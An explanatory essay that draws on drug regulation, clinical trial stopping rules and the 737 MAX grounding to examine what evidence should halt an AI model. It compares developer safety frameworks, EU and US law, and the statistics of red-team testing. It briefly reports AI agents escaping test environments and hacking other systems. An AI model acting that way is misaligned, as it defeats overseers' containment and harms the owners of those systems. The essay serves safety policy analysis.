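To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must show that the drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works, which by law means adequate and well-controlled studies. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the drug stays off the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally expected two convincing trials, but since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one trial with other confirming evidence.

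To withdraw an approved drug, the FDA must first present new evidence that raises a serious question about it, and the manufacturer can demand a hearing. The manufacturer still has to persuade the agency that the drug belongs on the market, so the formal burden of proof changes little. In practice, delay favours the manufacturer, which can keep selling the drug in the meantime. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on the basis of one trial. A larger trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawal in October 2020 and completed it in April 2023, so the drug stayed on sale for about four years after the larger trial.

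If a drug is an "imminent hazard", the health secretary can suspend its approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. Under the regulations, officials needn't wait for the injury to happen. A secretary has used this power once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin, which could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. Even then, doctors got about 90 days to move patients to other treatments.

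More often the manufacturer itself withdraws the drug. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 after a trial in which 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. A trial published in 2000 had already found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on another painkiller, naproxen. But it had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had protected patients and that Vioxx hadn't harmed them. The placebo comparison that resolved this question came four years later. AI testers can avoid this ambiguity with fairly little effort by running the same test on an earlier model whose behaviour in use they already know.

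Medicine's rule of approval before sale transfers to AI more easily than the kind of evidence used to approve drugs. A drug trial measures how often something happens to typical patients, and a pill doesn't change after approval. But an AI model can behave quite differently when a customer gives it new tools, and some users deliberately try to make it cause harm. Testers can learn little from a random sample of ordinary users about what the most malicious one could do.

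### How a trial's monitoring board decides

Large drug trials usually have a monitoring board of independent doctors and statisticians. It sees the results for each treatment group while the trial is running, and the researchers don't. The board can recommend stopping if the treatment is clearly harmful or clearly beneficial.

Checking a clinical trial's data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If researchers run that test at five points during the trial and stop at the first alarm, the chance rises to about 14%, and with ten tests to about 19%. When AI developers adjust a model and rerun a failed test until it passes, the repeated testing raises the chance of a false pass instead.

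A stopping boundary solves this by requiring stronger evidence early in the trial. Statisticians measure the evidence as a z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. In the common O'Brien-Fleming design, a trial with five equally spaced looks has boundaries of about 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Only a very large difference would stop the trial at the first look, but the last boundary is close to the 1.96 that a single test would need.

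The boundary for harm can be lower than the one for benefit. If the board stops a trial for benefit, doctors may give the drug to millions of people, so the result has to convince sceptics. Early results also tend to exaggerate benefits. When the board stops for harm, it is mainly protecting volunteers, who would lose only an unproven benefit, so it doesn't have to keep exposing them until the harm is certain.

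### The Women's Health Initiative

The best-known use of such boundaries is the Women's Health Initiative trial of estrogen plus progestin, hormones that millions of women took after menopause, partly in the hope of preventing heart disease. The trial's main paper, *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002), describes the decision to stop. The investigators randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to hormones or a placebo and planned to follow them for about eight and a half years.

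The plan set a one-sided 2.5% level for stopping because of benefit and a looser 5% level for harm. It made the harm boundary stricter for every monitored outcome except breast cancer, to allow for the number of outcomes. Breast cancer was the harm the investigators feared most, so its boundary was the easiest to cross. A global index also counted the first major event of any kind for each woman, to measure the overall balance of harm and benefit.

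By late 1999, after five interim analyses, the board had noticed small but consistent signs of harm to the heart and blood vessels. No boundary had been crossed, so the trial went on, but in 2000 and 2001 the board had the investigators tell participants about the extra heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. At the tenth analysis, on May 31, 2002, the z-score for breast cancer was −3.19, beyond the boundary of −2.32. The global index, at −1.62, also pointed towards harm. The board recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years. The paper reports these numbers of events:

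| Outcome | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive breast cancer | 166 | 124 | 1.26 |
| Coronary heart disease | 164 | 122 | 1.29 |
| Stroke | 127 | 85 | 1.41 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 70 | 31 | 2.13 |
| Colorectal cancer | 45 | 67 | 0.63 |
| Hip fracture | 44 | 62 | 0.66 |

A hazard ratio of 1.26 means the rate of breast cancer was 26% higher with hormones. The added risk for an individual woman was small, about 8 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women.

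The evidence on breast cancer was weaker than it looks from the z-score. The planned test gave more weight to cancers that appeared later, because a cancer caused by hormones should take years to develop. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.59, which corresponds to a z-score of about 2 and probably wouldn't have crossed the boundary. After adjustment for repeated looks at the data, the interval runs from 0.83 to 1.92, which includes no effect. This evidence was borderline by the standard for publishing a firm scientific conclusion. It was enough to stop the trial because the investigators had chosen the test and the boundary years earlier, and because the data on heart disease, strokes and clots also indicated harm.

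The board also kept the halt narrow. A parallel trial of estrogen alone continued until 2004, when its sponsor, the National Institutes of Health, stopped it because of strokes. That trial found no increase in breast cancer. Many doctors and patients were less careful and gave up hormones of every kind at every age, although the women in the 2002 trial were 63 on average when they joined. In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove most of the prominent warnings it had put on these drugs after the trial. A halt of one AI model could easily spread in the same way to models that nobody has tested.

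Developers could copy most of this design by writing down before testing which result will trigger a halt, setting a lower bar for the harm they fear most, and letting people with no stake in the release see the results first. But the boundary worked only because 290 women in the trial developed breast cancer. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, developers can't wait for events to accumulate, so they would have to set the boundary on something that comes earlier, such as a test score or a near miss.

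### The grounding of the 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators soon found that software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a bad sensor reading. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis, which a congressional committee later published, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second 737 MAX crashed three months later.

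- **Sunday, March 10, 2019.** An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.
- **Monday, March 11.** China's regulator ordered its airlines to stop flying the plane by 6 p.m. It had no data from the flight recorders, which searchers found that day. Its stated grounds were that both planes were newly delivered 737 MAX 8s and that both had crashed soon after takeoff. The FAA told other regulators that the plane was still airworthy.
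- **Tuesday, March 12.** The UK regulator closed its airspace to the plane, explaining that it *didn't* have enough information from the recorders. The EU's aviation agency suspended flights that evening because it couldn't exclude similar causes for the two crashes. Neither cited new physical evidence. The FAA said that its review had found no systemic performance issues and no basis for a grounding, and that no other regulator had given it data that would justify one.
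- **Wednesday, March 13.** Canada grounded the plane after its experts saw satellite tracking data in which the Ethiopian plane climbed and dropped much as the Lion Air plane had. Its transport minister said that this wasn't conclusive. The FAA grounded the plane later that day, citing the refined tracking data and new evidence from the wreckage about how the plane was configured just after takeoff. It said only that the similarities warranted investigating a possible shared cause.

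On Tuesday the FAA and the European agency reached opposite decisions from much the same evidence, because the FAA wanted data that showed a defect and the European agency wanted a reason to rule one out. This difference in the burden of proof changed the outcome by about a day.

Two crashes of a new model in five months are very informative, even though China's evidence on Monday looks thin. Suppose that the 737 MAX had made half a million flights and that modern jets have one fatal crash in every five million. The expected number of crashes would be 0.1, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 200. Because there are many types of aircraft, a sound one will eventually have a coincidence like this. Still, a regulator who had even a modest suspicion of the design after Lion Air had good reason to be much more worried by Sunday night. The preliminary report on the Ethiopian crash,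 published on April 4, confirmed that the same software had pushed the nose down.

The FAA had acted on less evidence in January 2013, when it grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery failures in nine days that killed nobody. So its insistence on data in 2019 didn't reflect a fixed rule in aviation.

Aviation's clearest parallel with AI is that every copy shares a design. A flaw in one 737 MAX was a reason to worry about all of them, and copies of an AI model are even more alike. Aviation's base rates don't carry over, because no one knows how many serious failures to expect from a sound AI model per million uses. When the 737 MAX was grounded, passengers could also fly on other planes with decades of good records, but the replacement for a halted AI model may be almost as new as the model it replaces.

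### Temporary measures and prompt review

In all three fields, people accept weaker evidence for a temporary measure and then review that measure quickly, often under explicit time limits. A federal judge can issue a restraining order without hearing from the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. The FDA can put a drug trial on hold if volunteers face an unreasonable and significant risk. Once the company has answered all of the FDA's concerns, the agency has 30 days to respond.

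In one of the quickest examples, US health agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on April 13, 2021, after six women developed a rare type of blood clot. More than 6.8 million doses had been given. The agencies needed time to look for other cases and to tell doctors that the usual treatment for clots could make this one worse. By April 23 they had found 15 cases, judged that the benefits still outweighed the risk, and ended the pause with a new warning. A year later, after more cases and with other vaccines widely available, the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who couldn't or wouldn't take another.

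A halt can last a long time even when the evidence is reviewed promptly. Investigators read the Ethiopian plane's recorders within a week, but what they found kept the 737 MAX out of American service for 20 months, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. After the findings, regulators had to decide whether Boeing had fixed the plane rather than whether to suspect it, and Boeing had to supply the evidence. A developer that halts a model for a week should likewise expect to have to show that it has fixed the problem if the week's tests confirm it.

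## What company policies and laws now require before a halt

Aviation regulators could ground the 737 MAX because lawmakers had given them that power long before. The European Union has been able to use a comparable power over AI models only since August 2026, and no American regulator has a power designed for halting them. Most decisions to halt a model therefore depend on safety frameworks, which developers write, interpret and revise themselves.

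### What a developer has to find

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of that harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI would "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. This is the most direct instruction to stop in the three frameworks compared here.

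OpenAI's process usually starts with automated tests, for which the company sets warning scores in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, treats a high score as one piece of evidence among several and can ask for slower, more thorough tests.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets an "alert threshold" to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level of ability, called a Critical Capability Level, before the next full assessment. Reaching the threshold leads to closer analysis and a response plan. If staff conclude that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but a team under pressure to release could move it to explain away a warning.

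Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse, such as help with a biological attack, only before external release. If a model can automate much of machine-learning research, the company also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. Crossing one doesn't by itself commit Anthropic to halt. For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including programs that block dangerous requests.

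Anthropic's firm promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, and only in certain competitive situations. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but met neither condition would not trigger the promises.

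### How sure the developer has to be

None of the three companies states its standard as a probability. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment once it is "confident" that they do. Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be at an "acceptable level" and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic recommends a "strong argument", for instance that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

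The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The same could fairly be said of the other two. A reader can't tell whether "sufficiently" means 90% sure or 99.9% sure, and under the cost formula those are very different policies.

The frameworks are better on the burden of proof. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer is supposed to show that its safeguards work. But below the threshold, the developer has much less to prove. Google DeepMind, for example, treats a model that hasn't reached any of its capability levels as acceptable. A lot therefore depends on how sure the developer must be that the model is below the threshold.

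Anthropic changed its approach in October 2024, replacing a fixed set of tests with a requirement to argue affirmatively that a model was far enough from the thresholds. By February 2026 that had become hard to do. On its policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which partly met the requirements that would have applied if the model had crossed the threshold. That seems a sensible way to treat a borderline finding, since the burden of an extra report was small compared with the harm a wrong guess might have done.

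OpenAI adopted a much more precise standard in August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

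This rule specifies a trigger, a burden of proof, a standard of evidence and a deadline. None of the frameworks specifies all four for a release. Such a rule is easier to write for a training job because pausing one for a few hours causes little disruption. The monitoring is more demanding, requiring roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run. One reason was preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity abilities. The company acted on weaker evidence than its framework strictly required. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

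However, some Astra training continued under stricter security. Whether this complied with the instruction to halt development depends on whether the new controls amounted to the missing Critical standard, which OpenAI decides. The company has said it will revise the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

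### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by OpenAI's leadership for one-year terms, only makes recommendations. Leadership can decide without the group, so the group can't block a release by refusing to finish its review. The board can reverse a decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, decide together. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent Anthropic's public mission. The board and the trust must approve the decision if it rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway. Anthropic also promises an outside review if a report on a highly capable model leaves out information readers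 need to judge the risk. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop a deployment.

Google DeepMind's framework leaves some decisions to "the appropriate governance function". A commentary on it, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of the April 2026 changes but calls the new governance section thin and says it provides limited accountability to outsiders.

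Whoever decides whether to halt a deployment will depend on staff to run the tests and write up the results. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### When a rival's conduct excuses going ahead

All three frameworks take competitors into account. OpenAI can lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and conclude that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

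Google DeepMind sets no such conditions. When it judges whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. It doesn't list this factor for releasing models that can automate AI research, and looks at the model's tendencies instead.

Under Anthropic's policy, competitors' conduct determines when the company must delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic has not promised to delay if one careless competitor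 is close behind, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too.

So when the companies can't find out what a rival has done, OpenAI leaves its safeguards unchanged, while Anthropic is not bound by its promise to delay. Anthropic expects to lack this information often, which seems right, since companies tend to keep unreleased models secret.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

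Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, whatever other companies did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the version that replaced it as the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep the parts that had worked and fix the rest.

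Anthropic's main reason, given in the new policy, is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused and the others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

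Critics reply that the old promise was unconditional and that people relied on it. If Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, they argue, it could have said so from the beginning. The decision was still damaging Anthropic's reputation in November, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the organisers cited the dropped commitment.

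If the argument about competitors is only that the harm would happen anyway, it barely raises the bar for a halt under the cost formula when the stakes are very high. Anthropic's stronger argument is that a pause would also deprive the world of the company's safety research and its influence on policy, which makes a needless halt more harmful. But the company is then estimating the value of its own continued work, and it has an obvious interest in a high estimate. Requiring the board and the trust to approve such arguments reduces this conflict of interest somewhat.

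Another weakness of all voluntary frameworks is that a company can rewrite its standard of evidence at any time, even in the week a bad finding arrives. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though most of the changes were small and it records each one publicly.

### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks using 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

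The total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost all the companies did badly on putting development on hold because they didn't specify the capability level at which they would pause. They also generally didn't quantify how much risk they would tolerate.

METR found that eight of twelve frameworks include conditions for halting development. This finding and the grades from Stelling and colleagues can both be true, because METR asked whether a framework contains such a condition, whereas Stelling and colleagues graded how good it is. A promise to stop if risks become unacceptable would count in METR's tally and still earn a low grade.

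Both comparisons cover versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks that the companies have since replaced. They also assess only the written frameworks, not what companies do. A company may ignore a good framework, or halt when it should despite a poor one, as OpenAI did with some of its training in August.

### The route to a recall in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies special duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Their providers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Articles 90 to 93 describe how the European Commission can get from a suspicion to an order:

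1. **Alert (Article 90).** A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It must give its facts and reasons.
2. **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the provider's documentation, including its test results, and any further information it needs.
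3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and even to the source code.
4. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

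The Commission can act without an alert, and it can settle a case by accepting a provider's proposed safeguards and making them legally binding.

The evidence required rises from one stage to the next. "Reason to suspect" resembles the reasonable suspicion that lets police stop a car. A "serious and substantiated concern" must come from an evaluation, but the concern is about a risk and doesn't require proof that harm will follow. No court has yet interpreted the phrase, but it probably means something like the *Pfizer* standard for banning an antibiotic, which was more than conjecture but less than conclusive evidence.

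The phrase applies only to requests to reduce a risk. Restriction and recall are listed separately, and their only stated condition is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". It would be strange if a recall needed weaker evidence than a new safeguard. EU law also requires public measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request under Article 93 up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose the same fine on a provider that refuses access for an evaluation. These enforcement powers have applied since August 2, 2026. The four articles set no timetable and do not provide for a separate emergency order. The European aviation agency suspended 737 MAX flights two days after the second crash, and the AI Office probably could not complete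 its steps that quickly unless the provider cooperated.

The burden of proof is split between the Commission, which has to substantiate its concern, and the provider, which has to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not anyone complains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. Under the code, they may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

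The Commission may soon test these powers. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to Reuters' account of a December 4 Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could act on a model on the market but might have little power over testing, where these incidents happened.

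### California and New York

Neither state's law gives anyone the power to stop a release because a model is dangerous. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

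SB 53 can still matter for a halt because it makes a company's own promises enforceable. A developer whose published framework says it will withhold a model above some threshold could face a penalty for releasing such a model. This also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a commitment to keep risk "acceptable".

It isn't clear how much of the frameworks described above this part of the law covers. OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic also handles SB 53's requirements separately from its voluntary policy. The attorney general may not be able to enforce a promise under this part of the law if it appears only in a voluntary document. However, SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made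 in good faith.

California nearly enacted a stronger law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm and allowed the attorney general to ask a court for an injunction. The state can halt some other uses of AI. For example, its vehicle regulator suspended a robotaxi company's permits in 2023.

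New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited deployments that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. When the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

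### Evidence for safety claims

American law has a general rule about evidence of safety, but it applies to what companies claim rather than to what they release. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The rule goes back to a 1972 case about Pfizer's advertisements for a sunburn treatment.

How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the benefits if the claim is true, the consequences if it is false, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider enough. Considering these factors is fairly close to weighing the two kinds of error. A company that claims a particular level of proof, for example by saying that "tests show" something, must have at least that level of proof.

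A 2025 FTC case shows how this could work for AI. Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had developed the tool mainly on academic writing, and that independent tests on general text found it was 53% accurate. A developer that tests a model only on short conversations and then advertises it as safe for long unsupervised work would have a similar problem.

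The FTC usually makes the company stop the claim, so the product can stay on sale. It can go further when a practice is unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after the FTC alleged that its system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters. The agency could in principle seek a similar order against a chatbot, but it would have to prove its case or negotiate a settlement, which usually happens well after release.

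In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The inquiry isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and it hasn't forced either company to withdraw a model.

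### No federal approval before release

There still appears to be no federal statute that requires a frontier model to pass a test before release. A 2023 executive order required developers to report the results of some safety tests to the government, but not to wait for approval, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began testing models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

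In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain valid unless a court or Congress overrides them.

| Instrument | Trigger | Standard | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Model reaches High or Critical capability | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | OpenAI, judged by its own leadership |
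| Google DeepMind's framework | Model reaches a tracked or critical level | Remaining risk is "acceptable" | Google DeepMind, judged internally |
| Anthropic's promise to delay | Highly capable model, plus clear or strong evidence about rivals | "Strong argument" for safety, or precautions that match rivals' | Anthropic on safety, but the promise lapses if evidence about rivals is missing |
| EU AI Act, Articles 90–93 | Panel alert or the Commission's own inquiry | "Serious and substantiated concern" for mitigation; "necessary and appropriate" for recall | Commission on the concern, provider on its duty to reduce risk |
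| California's SB 53 | Developer breaks its published framework or another duty | Proof of a violation; no power to halt | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer breaks a transparency or reporting duty | Proof of a violation; no power to halt | Attorney general |
| FTC substantiation rule | Company makes a factual claim about safety | "Reasonable basis" before the claim | Company must hold the evidence; FTC must prove that it didn't |

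## What a clean test and a single failure can prove

Company policies describe the required level of safety in words such as "acceptable", but the evidence often starts as a count. For example, a developer gives a model several hundred harmful requests and records how many it answers. Such a count can prove a lot about common failures but little about rare ones.

### No failures in 520 prompts

A model that passes all of n independent trials can still have a failure rate above zero, because a model that fails with probability p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest plausible failure rate is the p that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

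AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or 1 in 174. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. At 0.57%, a million uses would produce about 5,700 failures. To lower that upper limit to one failure per million uses, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

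Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more frequent than it is. The bound is a worst case, not an estimate, so a developer with 520 clean results shouldn't conclude that its model fails 0.57% of the time.

The bound also holds only if testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the detection was. If an automated grader misses half of a model's harmful answers, the bound for 520 prompts doubles to about 1.15%.

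### How far a clean run should change the odds

Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to measure how much a result should change anyone's mind, which an upper bound doesn't do. The ratio is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. If the odds start even and the ratio is 1/10, they become 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

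Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety tests. In the main example, a dangerous model fails at rate p and an acceptable one at half that rate, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For a clean run of n prompts:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With p at 1% and 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio is (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.073, so a clean run cuts the odds of danger nearly 14-fold. With p at 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and a clean run hardly changes the odds, because a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts.

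At a failure rate of 1%, a developer would need the following numbers of clean results:

- 138 to halve the odds of danger
- 299 to keep the chance that a dangerous model passes everything below 5%
- 458 to cut the odds tenfold
- 915 to cut the odds a hundredfold

If a dangerous release would be 100 times as bad as a needless halt and the odds that the system is dangerous start even, the cost formula requires cutting those odds a hundredfold. That is feasible at a 1% failure rate, but it takes 9,204 clean results at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

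Showing that a new model is safer than the old one is even harder. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%.

Kaur also calculates where this kind of testing stops being useful. If the budget allows at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run can halve the odds of danger only if p is above ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5), or about 1 in 72,000. For a hundredfold cut, p has to be above about 1 in 11,000. Below these rates, no benchmark within the budget is large enough, and Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below these rates.

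### Reaching rarer failures

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measure rare failures with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how probable it is under the original model compared with the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. If the same gain in efficiency applied to Kaur's clean runs, the boundary would drop to around one in a million. But the method estimates the risk for one prompt at a time, and testers need access to the model's internals.

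*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works in stages and needs no such access. It keeps the prompts that produced the worst responses, generates variations on them, and repeats. If one prompt in ten reaches each new level of severity, three stages are enough to estimate a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, the researchers tested for excessively long or repetitive answers, and their prompts came from a mathematical procedure, so the probabilities don't apply to real use.

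A third approach is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if it usually didn't, and projected how bad the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is a wide margin for a release decision, but a clean run alone gives no estimate of that risk.

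### When one failure outweighs a clean run

Most people would probably say that one harmful answer counts for more than hundreds of refusals. Kaur shows that this depends on the failure rate. For exactly one failure in n prompts, the likelihood ratio is 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹. With 520 prompts, the odds of danger change as follows:

| Failure rate of a dangerous model | After a clean run | After one failure |
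|---|---|---|
| 1% | Fall 13.7-fold | Fall 6.8-fold |
| 0.5% | Fall 3.7-fold | Fall 1.8-fold |
| 0.2% | Fall 1.7-fold | Rise 1.2-fold |
| 0.1% | Fall 1.3-fold | Rise 1.5-fold |
| 0.01% | Fall 1.03-fold | Rise 1.9-fold |

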